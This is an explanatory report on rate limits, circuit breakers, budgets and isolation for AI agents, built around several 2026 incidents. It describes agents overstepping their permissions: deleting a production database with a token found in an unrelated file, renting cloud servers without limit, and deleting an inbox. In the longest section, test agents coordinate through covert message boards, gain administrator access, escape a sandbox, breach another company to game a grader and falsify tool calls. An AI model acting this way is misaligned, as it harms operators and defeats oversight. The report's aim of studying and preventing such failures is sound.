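Unlike a retry budget, a circuit breaker can stop first attempts as well as retries. As API Evangelist explains, it has three states. When it is closed, calls go through while the breaker counts failures. If failures reach a threshold, it opens, and further calls fail at once without reaching the service. After a waiting period it becomes half-open and lets through a trial call. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

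*Napkin Problem 11* describes a website that looks up each visitor's login in a separate store. After a few timeouts, the circuit breaker opens for 15 seconds, and the site treats visitors as logged out instead of making them wait for an error.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they make one decision for a service that may be only partly broken. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, imagines a database that splits customers by name across three groups of machines, one of which is overloaded. Opening the breaker cuts off customers in the other two groups, whose service was working, while leaving it closed does nothing to relieve the overloaded group. A separate breaker for each group would avoid this, but the client would need to know how the database divides its data, and Brooker thinks clients mostly shouldn't.

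However, a partial failure can also become a nearly complete one without a breaker. Google describes a frontend that receives 1,000 requests a second and has slots to handle 1,000 at once. If 5% of the requests never get an answer and the frontend waits 100 seconds for each, those requests alone would need 5,000 slots. The frontend then fails about 80% of all requests, although only 5% depend on the broken part. Failing quickly, as an open breaker does, would free those slots, and so would a shorter deadline. If the frontend waited only one second, the stuck requests would take up 50 slots.

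Some of Brooker's readers proposed a compromise in which the circuit breaker stops only retries and always lets first attempts through. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) compared this with a token bucket in a simulation of 100 clients calling an unreliable service. Both methods kept the success rate high when few calls failed and avoided most of the extra load from retries when many did. However, the breakers opened at about half the intended failure rate because each client relied on its own small sample of calls.

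When Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients, the breakers opened even earlier. But each client's token bucket started full and had too little traffic to empty it, so clients kept retrying almost without restriction. Sharing information between clients would help but would make the system much more complex. The simulation did not include overload, so it can't show which method would end a retry storm faster.

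Amazon's guidance is to limit retries with token buckets rather than circuit breakers, because a circuit breaker switches the system abruptly between two modes, which is hard to test and can lengthen recovery.

### Cells and shuffle sharding

A company can also limit which customers an overload reaches by dividing a service into cells, each a separate copy that handles a fixed share of the customers. With ten equal cells, a fault that stays in one cell affects a tenth of the customers. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that this benefit shrinks if cells have to call one another. If a complicated lookup service assigns requests to cells, that service becomes the new weak point. Brooker adds that a client's circuit breaker can defeat the purpose of cells by treating one failed cell as a failure of the whole service.

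Shuffle sharding gives each customer its own combination of machines. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a service with eight workers, which could be servers or queues. If engineers divide them into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both workers in a pair takes down a quarter of all customers. But eight workers can form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If engineers spread customers evenly over all 28, only one customer in 28, or 3.6%, shares both workers with the customer causing the trouble.

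Of the other 27 pairs, 15 share no worker with the affected pair and 12 share one. Customers assigned to those 12 pairs, 43% of the total, lose half of their capacity, and their programs must retry failed requests on the other worker. Shuffle sharding therefore relies on retries, and the surviving workers need enough spare capacity to handle them. Two troublesome customers with no worker in common would disable four workers and cut off the six pairs made up entirely of those workers, or 21% of customers.

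The protection improves quickly with more workers. Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. Amazon can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding* describes a smaller system that gives each customer four of 50 partitions. Two random customers have a 71% chance of sharing none. However, some partitions may get more work than others.

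Neither method helps when every customer depends on the same faulty component. Before the October outage, AWS ran its three Enactors independently in separate groups of data centres, but they all wrote to the same DNS record, and an error in that record cut off everyone who used it. The separation between regions contained the failure better. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. But Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, had a defect that made it call Northern Virginia to check certain users' group memberships, so for about an hour and a half those users could not run queries in any region.

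## Single agents in 2026: a $50,000 loop and a nine-second deletion

Retry storms usually need many clients, but a single AI agent can do serious damage by repeating a small action thousands of times or by taking one large action.

### The ledger loop

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes the most expensive loop. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case. A global financial company, unnamed in both sources, used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent had permission to read and change the company's internal billing databases directly.

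One record contained a corrupted null value. The agent called a formatting tool on it, and the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of skipping it or asking a person, and every attempt set off more paid calls. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill writes that somebody eventually caught the loop but doesn't say who did or how they stopped it.

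These figures imply an average of at least 250 calls a minute at about $3.33 each, or $833 a minute. The table shows what different caps would have done if the agent had kept to that pace for exactly an hour.

| Cap | Setting | First takes effect after | Cost of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Burst of 10 calls, then 10 a minute | 2.5 seconds | $2,033 |
| Budget in calls | 200 calls | 48 seconds | $667 |
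| Budget in money | $500 | 36 seconds | $500 |
| Circuit breaker | 5 failed calls in a row | 1.2 seconds | $17 |
| Alert based on day-old billing data | $500 | About a day | $50,000 |

The rate limit takes effect quickly but doesn't end the loop, which continues to cost $2,000 an hour. If the loop had started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody had checked until 6 a.m. on Monday, the bill would have been about $120,000, more than the company paid.

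The circuit breaker looks best, but it depends on the surrounding program detecting a failure. If the agent writes a different wrong correction each time and the database accepts it, the breaker counts every call as a success.

How well a call budget contains a loop depends on whether it applies to the whole job or to each record. If the ledger had 10,000 records and the company allowed 12,000 calls for the whole job, the loop could have run for 48 minutes and cost $40,000. A budget of 20 calls per record would have ended it in about five seconds, at a cost of $67, and the agent could have set the bad record aside and carried on with the rest.

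The price per call may also have risen during the loop. Agents often send their history with each request, so requests get longer and more expensive as a loop continues. If the price had risen steadily from almost nothing, the first $500 would have paid for 1,500 calls, and the agent would have taken six minutes to reach the money budget. The company would still have lost only $500, but the agent would have had ten times as many chances to change the database as at a constant price.

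A concurrency cap might have helped too. More than four calls a second is fast for one agent that waits for each response before making the next call. If each call took ten seconds, about 42 would have been running at once, and a cap of five would have cut the cost to about $6,000 an hour.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents unattended, recommends checking the rate and the total spent before each paid call, then halting the agent and alerting a person when the next call would exceed a limit. An agent that meets an error it can't resolve should also stop. Mandiant gives broader advice on autonomous systems, including stronger identity controls and real-time monitoring of behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, adds that Mandiant wants organisations to control which systems their AI can access. With monitoring alone, the agent would have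 spent another $8,333 if a person had taken ten minutes to respond to an alarm.

None of the spending caps protects the billing databases. An agent can make 150 wrong changes within a $500 budget, and one of them may cost more than all the calls combined. Churchill suggests letting the agent propose corrections and having a person or a separate check apply them. The loop would still have wasted some money, but it could not have changed live transactions.

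### The DN42 bill

On 9 May 2026, an agent using the name JertLinc3522 asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the Internet's main routes. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account by a member of the network. The agent said its user wanted an index of DN42 by the following week, when its AWS key would expire. It asked the administrators to register it, and they told it to read the guide.

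InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the key gave the agent full access to the user's AWS account. The agent rented five servers with 48 processors each, along with load balancers and other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits a second. Many DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented machines, and they estimated that one costing $5 a month could have done the scan. The agent also applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the equipment.

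The user stopped the agent after about a day, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Servers of this type cost a little over $2 an hour at AWS's list price, so five would have cost about $260 for the day. Most of the bill must have come from the duplicates, the other services and network traffic. The oversized plan was a single mistake, and repeating the template multiplied it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns of this pattern, in which an agent makes one wrong decision and then makes things worse by acting on it.

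In the ledger case, each call cost money once. A call that rents a server starts a charge that continues until somebody shuts the server down, even if the agent has stopped. This changes what a rate limit can do. Suppose each server costs *c* an hour, and a token bucket allows *B* launches at once and *r* more per hour. If nobody shuts anything down, the total cost after *t* hours is at most about

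*c*(*Bt* + *rt*²/2)

With *B* at five, *r* at five an hour and *c* at $2, the cost is about $15 after one hour and $3,120 after 24. The squared term appears because the agent keeps adding servers while the old ones are still being billed. A cap of five servers at a time would limit the cost to $240 a day, however often the agent applied its template. A concurrency cap worked poorly against the looping email agent, but it works well for anything billed by the hour, provided it counts the things running and not just the calls that start them.

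How quickly someone notices matters just as much. According to InfoQ, AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so a budget alert may arrive after the money is spent. AWS's activity log records server launches within minutes, so an alert on launches of large servers could have reached the user while the bill was still small.

InfoQ reports the same delay in a case where an attacker stole an AWS key from a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month. The attacker used the key to run up $14,000 in charges for AI models in one day. The agency's chatbot was supposed to use a cheap model, but its key gave access to every model.

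Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the theft, recommends blocking expensive server types in any account that an agent uses. Requests to launch them then fail without anyone having to notice the problem. This limits the cost of each server but not the number, so an agent that keeps reapplying a template could still rent hundreds of small ones. The block therefore works better with a cap on the number of servers.

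The user concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". They also proposed restarting with a small agent, a restricted AWS key and a scanning speed of at most 100 megabits a second. The restricted key would have addressed the bill directly. The speed limit would have spared DN42's members some traffic, but it would not have reduced the cost of renting the servers, which is the same whether they are idle or busy.

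### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which its customers were using, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had been doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.

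PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X. The agent found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Deleting it required a token, which works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created this token to manage web domains and hadn't realised that it could also delete volumes. The volume held both the production data and the recent backups, so one call deleted both.

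MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the whole sequence took nine seconds and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it.

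The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database…”* advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own explanation. When asked why it did something, a model produces a plausible answer that may not match what led to the action. That doubt applies to the agent's reported reasons, not to the loss of the volume.

### Why a rate limit could not have saved the database

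One call could destroy PocketOS's entire database and its recent backups, so a limit of one deletion per day or per task would have allowed all of the damage. A limit of zero would have worked, but that is a permission rule. Slowing all of the agent's calls would only have delayed the deletion, because nobody had a reason to look for it in the meantime. A spending cap would not have stopped it either, since the call cost PocketOS nothing.

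A circuit breaker that tripped on the credential mismatch might have stopped the agent before the deletion. But coding agents run into errors constantly, and a breaker that called a person after each one would make them almost useless. A narrower rule, that an agent must stop when its own credentials don't work and may not look for others, would interrupt far less work.

Another deletion shows where a rate limit does help. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it, according to ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, which was over before anyone could have reacted, this one removed messages one after another. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have limited her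 losses to ten messages for each minute she took to reach the machine, plus any initial burst.

### What could have saved it

A narrower credential would have prevented both the outage and the loss. If the token had worked only for domains, or only in staging, Railway would have refused the call regardless of the agent's judgement or which files it had read. For this to work, the hosting company must offer tokens with narrow permissions. It must also make clear what each token allows, because customers who don't know that a token can delete a volume have no reason to guard it carefully enough.

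Approval would also have prevented both, if Railway had refused to delete a production volume until a person confirmed it through a channel the agent couldn't use. An instruction to the agent is much weaker. Yue had given one, and later explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction. The confirmation must also show the person what they are about to delete. Someone asked to approve removing a volume for a staging job might well say yes, but would probably stop if the message listed the live database and its backups.

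Limiting approval requests to irreversible actions could help keep people from getting tired of them and clicking through, which is the usual objection to approvals. These requests would be fairly rare if Anthropic's rough estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible is right, though the share could be much higher for agents that manage servers.

With delayed deletion, the hosting company takes the volume out of service at once but keeps the data for, say, seven days before erasing it. PocketOS's software would still have stopped working, but PocketOS would have noticed the outage and could have had the volume reattached. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion, which may be months for an archive that nobody opens. Someone also has to pay to store unwanted data, and some customers need to erase personal information promptly. If the token that allows deletion also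 allows skipping the delay, an agent may skip it while trying to fix a problem.

Separate backups limit the loss even when every other safeguard fails, but only if the agent's credentials can't reach them. With hourly backups in another account, PocketOS would have lost at most about an hour of bookings, plus the time it took to restore the rest. Backups help less against an error like the one in the ledger. A wrong entry can go unnoticed, so the next backup may copy it, and after enough time no clean copy remains.

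### How the incidents became known

The three cases became public in different ways. Security consultants described the ledger case without naming the company, so outsiders can't check the bill or ask about the transactions. The DN42 agent introduced itself to strangers on a public site, and one of them wrote about it. Crane posted about PocketOS under his own name, and ChatAI counted 4.5 million views. A company that loses $500 to a loop, or restores a deleted table from a backup, has little reason to tell anyone.

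Retellings can add errors. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, says Lan Tian ran the agent and received the bill, but Lan Tian was a network member writing about somebody else's agent. ChatAI dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Collections of incidents can inherit such mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, has an AI-written summary.

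Incident counts don't show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The list shows that the three cases here are not isolated, but it doesn't include how many agents ran without trouble. The failure rate would be about one in 5,300 if the 188 cases came from a million tasks, and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Unreported cases could make either rate many times higher.

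Surveys avoid some of this bias because they also ask companies that never disclosed their incidents. Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which most enterprises running agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. According to Cross's summary, more than a third of these incidents caused direct financial loss. But a company with 10,000 agents and one small mishap counts the same as a company whose only agent deleted its database. To estimate the risk of a single task, researchers would need the number of harmful actions and the total number of actions from the same group of agents. Model providers and cloud companies could most easily collect both because they already log the calls, but they would need customers to tell them which calls were mistakes.

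## OpenAI's July 2026 incident as a failure to stop a group of agents

The agents in those three incidents worked alone. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated to break out of their isolated test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, and five days before the intrusion its staff finished repairing a service that the agents had overloaded.

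### Notes between agents

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where most agents are supposed to work alone. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal service. Many agents used the same credential for this service. They could also write to it, so they could leave things for one another.

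OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent in a training run on 12 May whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach. The agent left a note in the package service asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board.

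OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The new model could still access the earlier notes. Agents running on this model later did most of the damage.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

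Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that this was the second time in about a month that staff had seen the board. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. One possible reason is that suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test, so an alert seems less alarming than elsewhere.

### The overload of 4 July

The agents kept writing to the package service until it became unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and changes only an administrator could have made. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. They had also brought a rebuilt copy of the service online. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations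 on 7 July.

The rebuild also wiped the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's later summary describes the clearing as a side effect of the rebuild. The summary's account fits better with leaders not knowing about the board, and it would explain why nobody was watching for a new one.

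A new board appeared on 8 July. It used a different feature of the same service and needed no credential, so neither the revocations nor the new blocks prevented it. Agents started at least two boards that day, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. The second became the main one, and within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

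On the ARPANET, restarted machines failed again because their neighbours still held copies of the bad updates. OpenAI's rebuild removed the old messages but left several causes of the activity in place. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents also had very large reasoning budgets, and the more reasoning they used, the more likely they were to join the activity.

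The model's training was another cause, and deleting messages could not undo it. OpenAI had trained the model while agents could reach the first board and the internet, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the second board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of these 700 ran on the persistent research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

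The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The researchers had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that these covered slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. Because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on that model had joined the attack. The researchers caught several errors in the model's analysis and expect that others remain.

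This review did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the history of missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. More records may emerge, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. OpenAI also hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

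### The intrusion

Agents first got into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. Once one agent had shown the others that it was possible, more quickly joined in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

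On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had been looking for solutions to the test. METR, however, found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier.

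Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and others that withdrew. But one agent's refusal did not remove the message that the others were reading. If 99% of those 533 agents had refused, about five would still have gone ahead, and any of them could have posted what it found.

The agents also had their own stop signals, such as HOLD and VETO, which they used mainly to avoid disrupting one another's work. The signals were weak safeguards. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another paused because it thought an action would cause unauthorised harm, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

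At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the lack of useful results may also have contributed to the drop.

If METR is right, the most effective stop on OpenAI's side before 19 July was accidental. It was incomplete, because the surviving agents kept the access the group had gained. On 13 July they downloaded Hugging Face's source code and regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service. Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems that day.

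### From the alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts for the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents broke out of the package service into the machines that ran it and read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the security tool.

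In a separate run that day, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this, so a quarantine also has to cover the data that agents leave behind.

On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of the credentials, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and later removed the package service from the research environment.

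By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Staff then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### What the volume revealed and concealed

The overload on 4 July exposed a compromise that the investigation of 27 June had missed, but only because the agents happened to exceed the service's capacity. A larger server might have kept running, and OpenAI might not have investigated. OpenAI reports no outage while the second board grew to more than 70,000 messages and files.

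The total volume is also a poor guide to what the agents were doing. The table, based on METR's figures, shows what the main board's storage area contained when OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

| Contents | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | About 63,000 | 0.3% |
| Fragments of files | About 1.05 million | 5% |
| Other entries | About 18.9 million | 94% |

Agents split each file into about 180 fragments on average, so sharing one file produced far more entries than posting the message that started the attack. In a sample of the other entries, METR found that more than 90% were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package use. Ordinary use therefore accounted for less than a million of the 20 million entries. An alarm set at five times the normal number of writes would probably have gone off, but responders would still have had to find the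 messages.

The volume of activity was also a poor guide to danger. About 93% of the board's entries date from 7 to 13 July, so the board was probably much quieter on 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. That day's alert was triggered by the kind of access agents were using rather than how much they were doing.

### Limits that might have helped

Nobody has published a test of which limits would have stopped the agents, so any answer is an inference from these accounts.

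Separate credentials would have let responders see which run had written each note and cut off one agent without disturbing the others. They would not have prevented the second board, which needed no credential. To prevent that board, the service would have had to refuse every write without a credential and hide each run's activity from the other runs. The agents' legitimate work required them to download packages but did not require them to leave anything that other agents could read. Giving each run its own copy of the service would have removed the shared space, but it would have used more storage and slowed downloads.

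Limiting each agent to one write a minute would have slowed the transfer of files but barely affected the messages. The 63,000 messages average about 53 per agent, or roughly ten a day, and the limit would have allowed 1,440 a day. A cap on the whole group's writes works better. If the service had allowed 1,000 agent-created entries across all runs and then stopped accepting them, the main board would have reached the cap within three hours, about two days before the intrusion. The service would have had to count these entries separately from the packages it stored automatically, which may have numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

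Either cap would also have to be set somewhere the agents couldn't change it. They gained administrator access to the service at least three times, so they might have changed any limit in its settings. A separate machine in front of the service could enforce the cap instead.

Counting calls from the agents' own records would be risky too. METR found tool calls that agents had falsified in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, although all appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from those METR received.

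A rule to halt the run after an unexplained overload would have changed little on its own, because OpenAI did pause a number of evaluations after the outage. The weak point was the decision to restart. Responders had explained how agents gained administrator access, but the leaders in charge still didn't know that agents were exchanging messages, or why. A stricter rule would keep the run stopped until someone could explain what the agents had been writing, which the responders of 27 June already partly knew.

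OpenAI could also have restarted with a small group, as a half-open circuit breaker lets through a trial call, but it launched tens of thousands of agents over the next few days. If there were 30,000, about 4% joined the board, so a trial with 500 agents might have included 20 that were inclined to join. But the second wave of message boards took most of a day to appear even with far more agents running, so an hour-long trial would probably not have revealed the problem.

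Smaller reasoning budgets might also have reduced participation, but OpenAI runs ExploitGym to measure the most its models can do, and a tight budget would hide some of their ability. Removing the unsolved tasks has the same drawback, since a new model might be the first to solve one.

### The changes OpenAI announced

Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed the activity was real, so they would have been expected to pause it if the alert had counted as severe. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

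The rule applies to alerts from a system that monitors chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring did not cover the runs in the incident. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

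Other changes address the slow shutdown. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when people don't respond to alerts. New procedures will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate. OpenAI has also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and restricted their network access.

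These controls may not be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. False alarms could also take up responders' time. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 as severe, a batch of 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms. Responders would spend 15 hours ruling them out, at half an hour per alarm,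 and might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

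## Limits built into agent systems, and tests of them

OpenAI added many of its controls after its agents had escaped. Developers can instead set limits before an agent starts work, by building them into the system that runs it. GitHub, Microsoft and AWS have each published designs for this, and two research groups have measured how much harm such limits prevent and how many legitimate tasks they interrupt.

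### One run in GitHub Agentic Workflows

Agentic Workflows on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, let a project run an AI agent automatically when a chosen event occurs. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the limits on these runs. Suppose a project uses an agent to read each new issue (a bug report or request), reply to it and pass simple bugs to a coding agent. When a stranger opens an issue, a run begins.

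The project may have limited how many runs one person can start, for example to five an hour. A preliminary job counts that person's recent runs and cancels the new one if it exceeds the limit. This keeps one person from making the project pay for hundreds of agent runs by opening hundreds of issues. By default, the limit exempts anyone with permission to change the project, so it wouldn't stop a team member's faulty script. It also counts each account separately, so 100 accounts could start 500 runs an hour.

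The run may then have to wait, because only one agent job at a time can use each AI engine, and GitHub separately restricts overlapping runs of the same workflow. A hundred new issues therefore don't start a hundred agents at once. But if the agent answers every issue wrongly, the cap only slows it down. If each run takes two minutes, it could still post 30 wrong answers an hour.

The agent times out 20 minutes after it starts, unless the project changes the setting. The timeout ends a loop inside a single run, which the concurrency cap would let continue. The loop's cost before then depends on its speed; at the ledger loop's $833 a minute, it would be nearly $17,000. A project can also set a date after which no agent job starts, but this doesn't interrupt jobs already running.

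While it runs, the agent can read the project but not change it. If it wrongly concludes that it should delete a file, it has no permission to do so. To post its reply, the agent submits a request, which a separate job checks and carries out. Using a separate job also lets GitHub count and delay what the agent produces.

GitHub posts the reply from a bot account, and nothing that account posts starts another workflow. Without this rule, an agent that opened an issue could set off its own workflow, which might open another issue, much as ARMM reacted to its own messages. Unlike the makers of mail programs, GitHub runs both the account that posts and the system that starts workflows, so it can apply the rule without anyone else's cooperation.

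A run can still start more work deliberately, by assigning a task to an agent or another bot, or by launching a second workflow. By default, it may do each of these once. GitHub explains that without a cap, one run could start three agents, each of which could start three more. At that rate, the tenth round alone would start 59,049 agents. A cap of one prevents this growth because it holds R at 1 or below for each kind of output. However, a chain with R at exactly 1 never ends. A workflow that always launched one successor could fill the day with 72 runs of 20 minutes each, with every run staying within its cap. A fixed stop date on each workflow would end the chain, as would a hop count like the one mail servers use.

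GitHub also adds a ten-second delay between agent assignments and a five-second delay between workflow launches, and projects can't turn these off. The delays matter only if a project raises the caps, since a run with a single assignment has nothing to delay. Five assignments take about 40 seconds, which spreads the load but gives people little time to notice a mistake.

These counts don't limit the damage from a single output, such as one that launches the workflow for updating a live website. A project can require a person to approve such a launch first. In this example, the stranger's issue gets an automatic reply, but a change to the live site would wait for a reviewer.

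### Microsoft's privilege levels and AWS's budgets

Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* is a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, software that developers can add to their own agents. The toolkit gives each agent a token bucket whose size depends on the agent's privilege level.

| Privilege level | Calls per second | Burst | Most calls in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, for new or untrusted agents | 5 | 10 | 18,010 |
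| Standard | 20 | 40 | 72,040 |
| Privileged | 50 | 100 | 180,100 |
| Root, for infrastructure | 100 | 200 | 360,200 |

These defaults are too generous to contain most mistakes. The ledger loop made about 4.2 calls a second if it ran for close to an hour, so even the sandbox limit might not have blocked any of them. Agents with more privileges also get larger allowances, although their mistakes can do more damage. This makes sense for sharing capacity, since infrastructure programs may need to make many calls. To limit harm, a developer might want to give agents with more privileges smaller allowances for actions such as deletions.

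The toolkit's kill switch stops an agent immediately and records the reason, such as repeated violations of a rate limit. It also rolls back any unfinished steps of a longer job. If an agent has opened a request to change some code and started testing it, the toolkit can reverse both steps. It can reverse a step only if somebody has written a way to undo it, which isn't possible for an email that has already been sent. Each use of the switch stops only one agent in one session, while OpenAI's responders needed to find and stop hundreds.

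AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends spending budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The system should check them before every call, which avoids the delay that made billing alerts useless in the DN42 case. A cycle budget catches one unusually expensive step, a task budget catches a long series of cheap ones, and a daily budget catches many tasks that are each within their limits. AWS also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because each call costs money and so does processing its result.

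As spending approaches the daily budget, AWS would gradually slow all the agents instead of stopping them, because stopping every agent on a busy day would interrupt useful work. It would abruptly stop only individual sessions that have clearly run away, since slowing a session stuck in a loop would only make it waste money for longer. Distinguishing a loop from a long task is hard, and AWS gives neither thresholds nor test results.

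### Four limits against inflated bills

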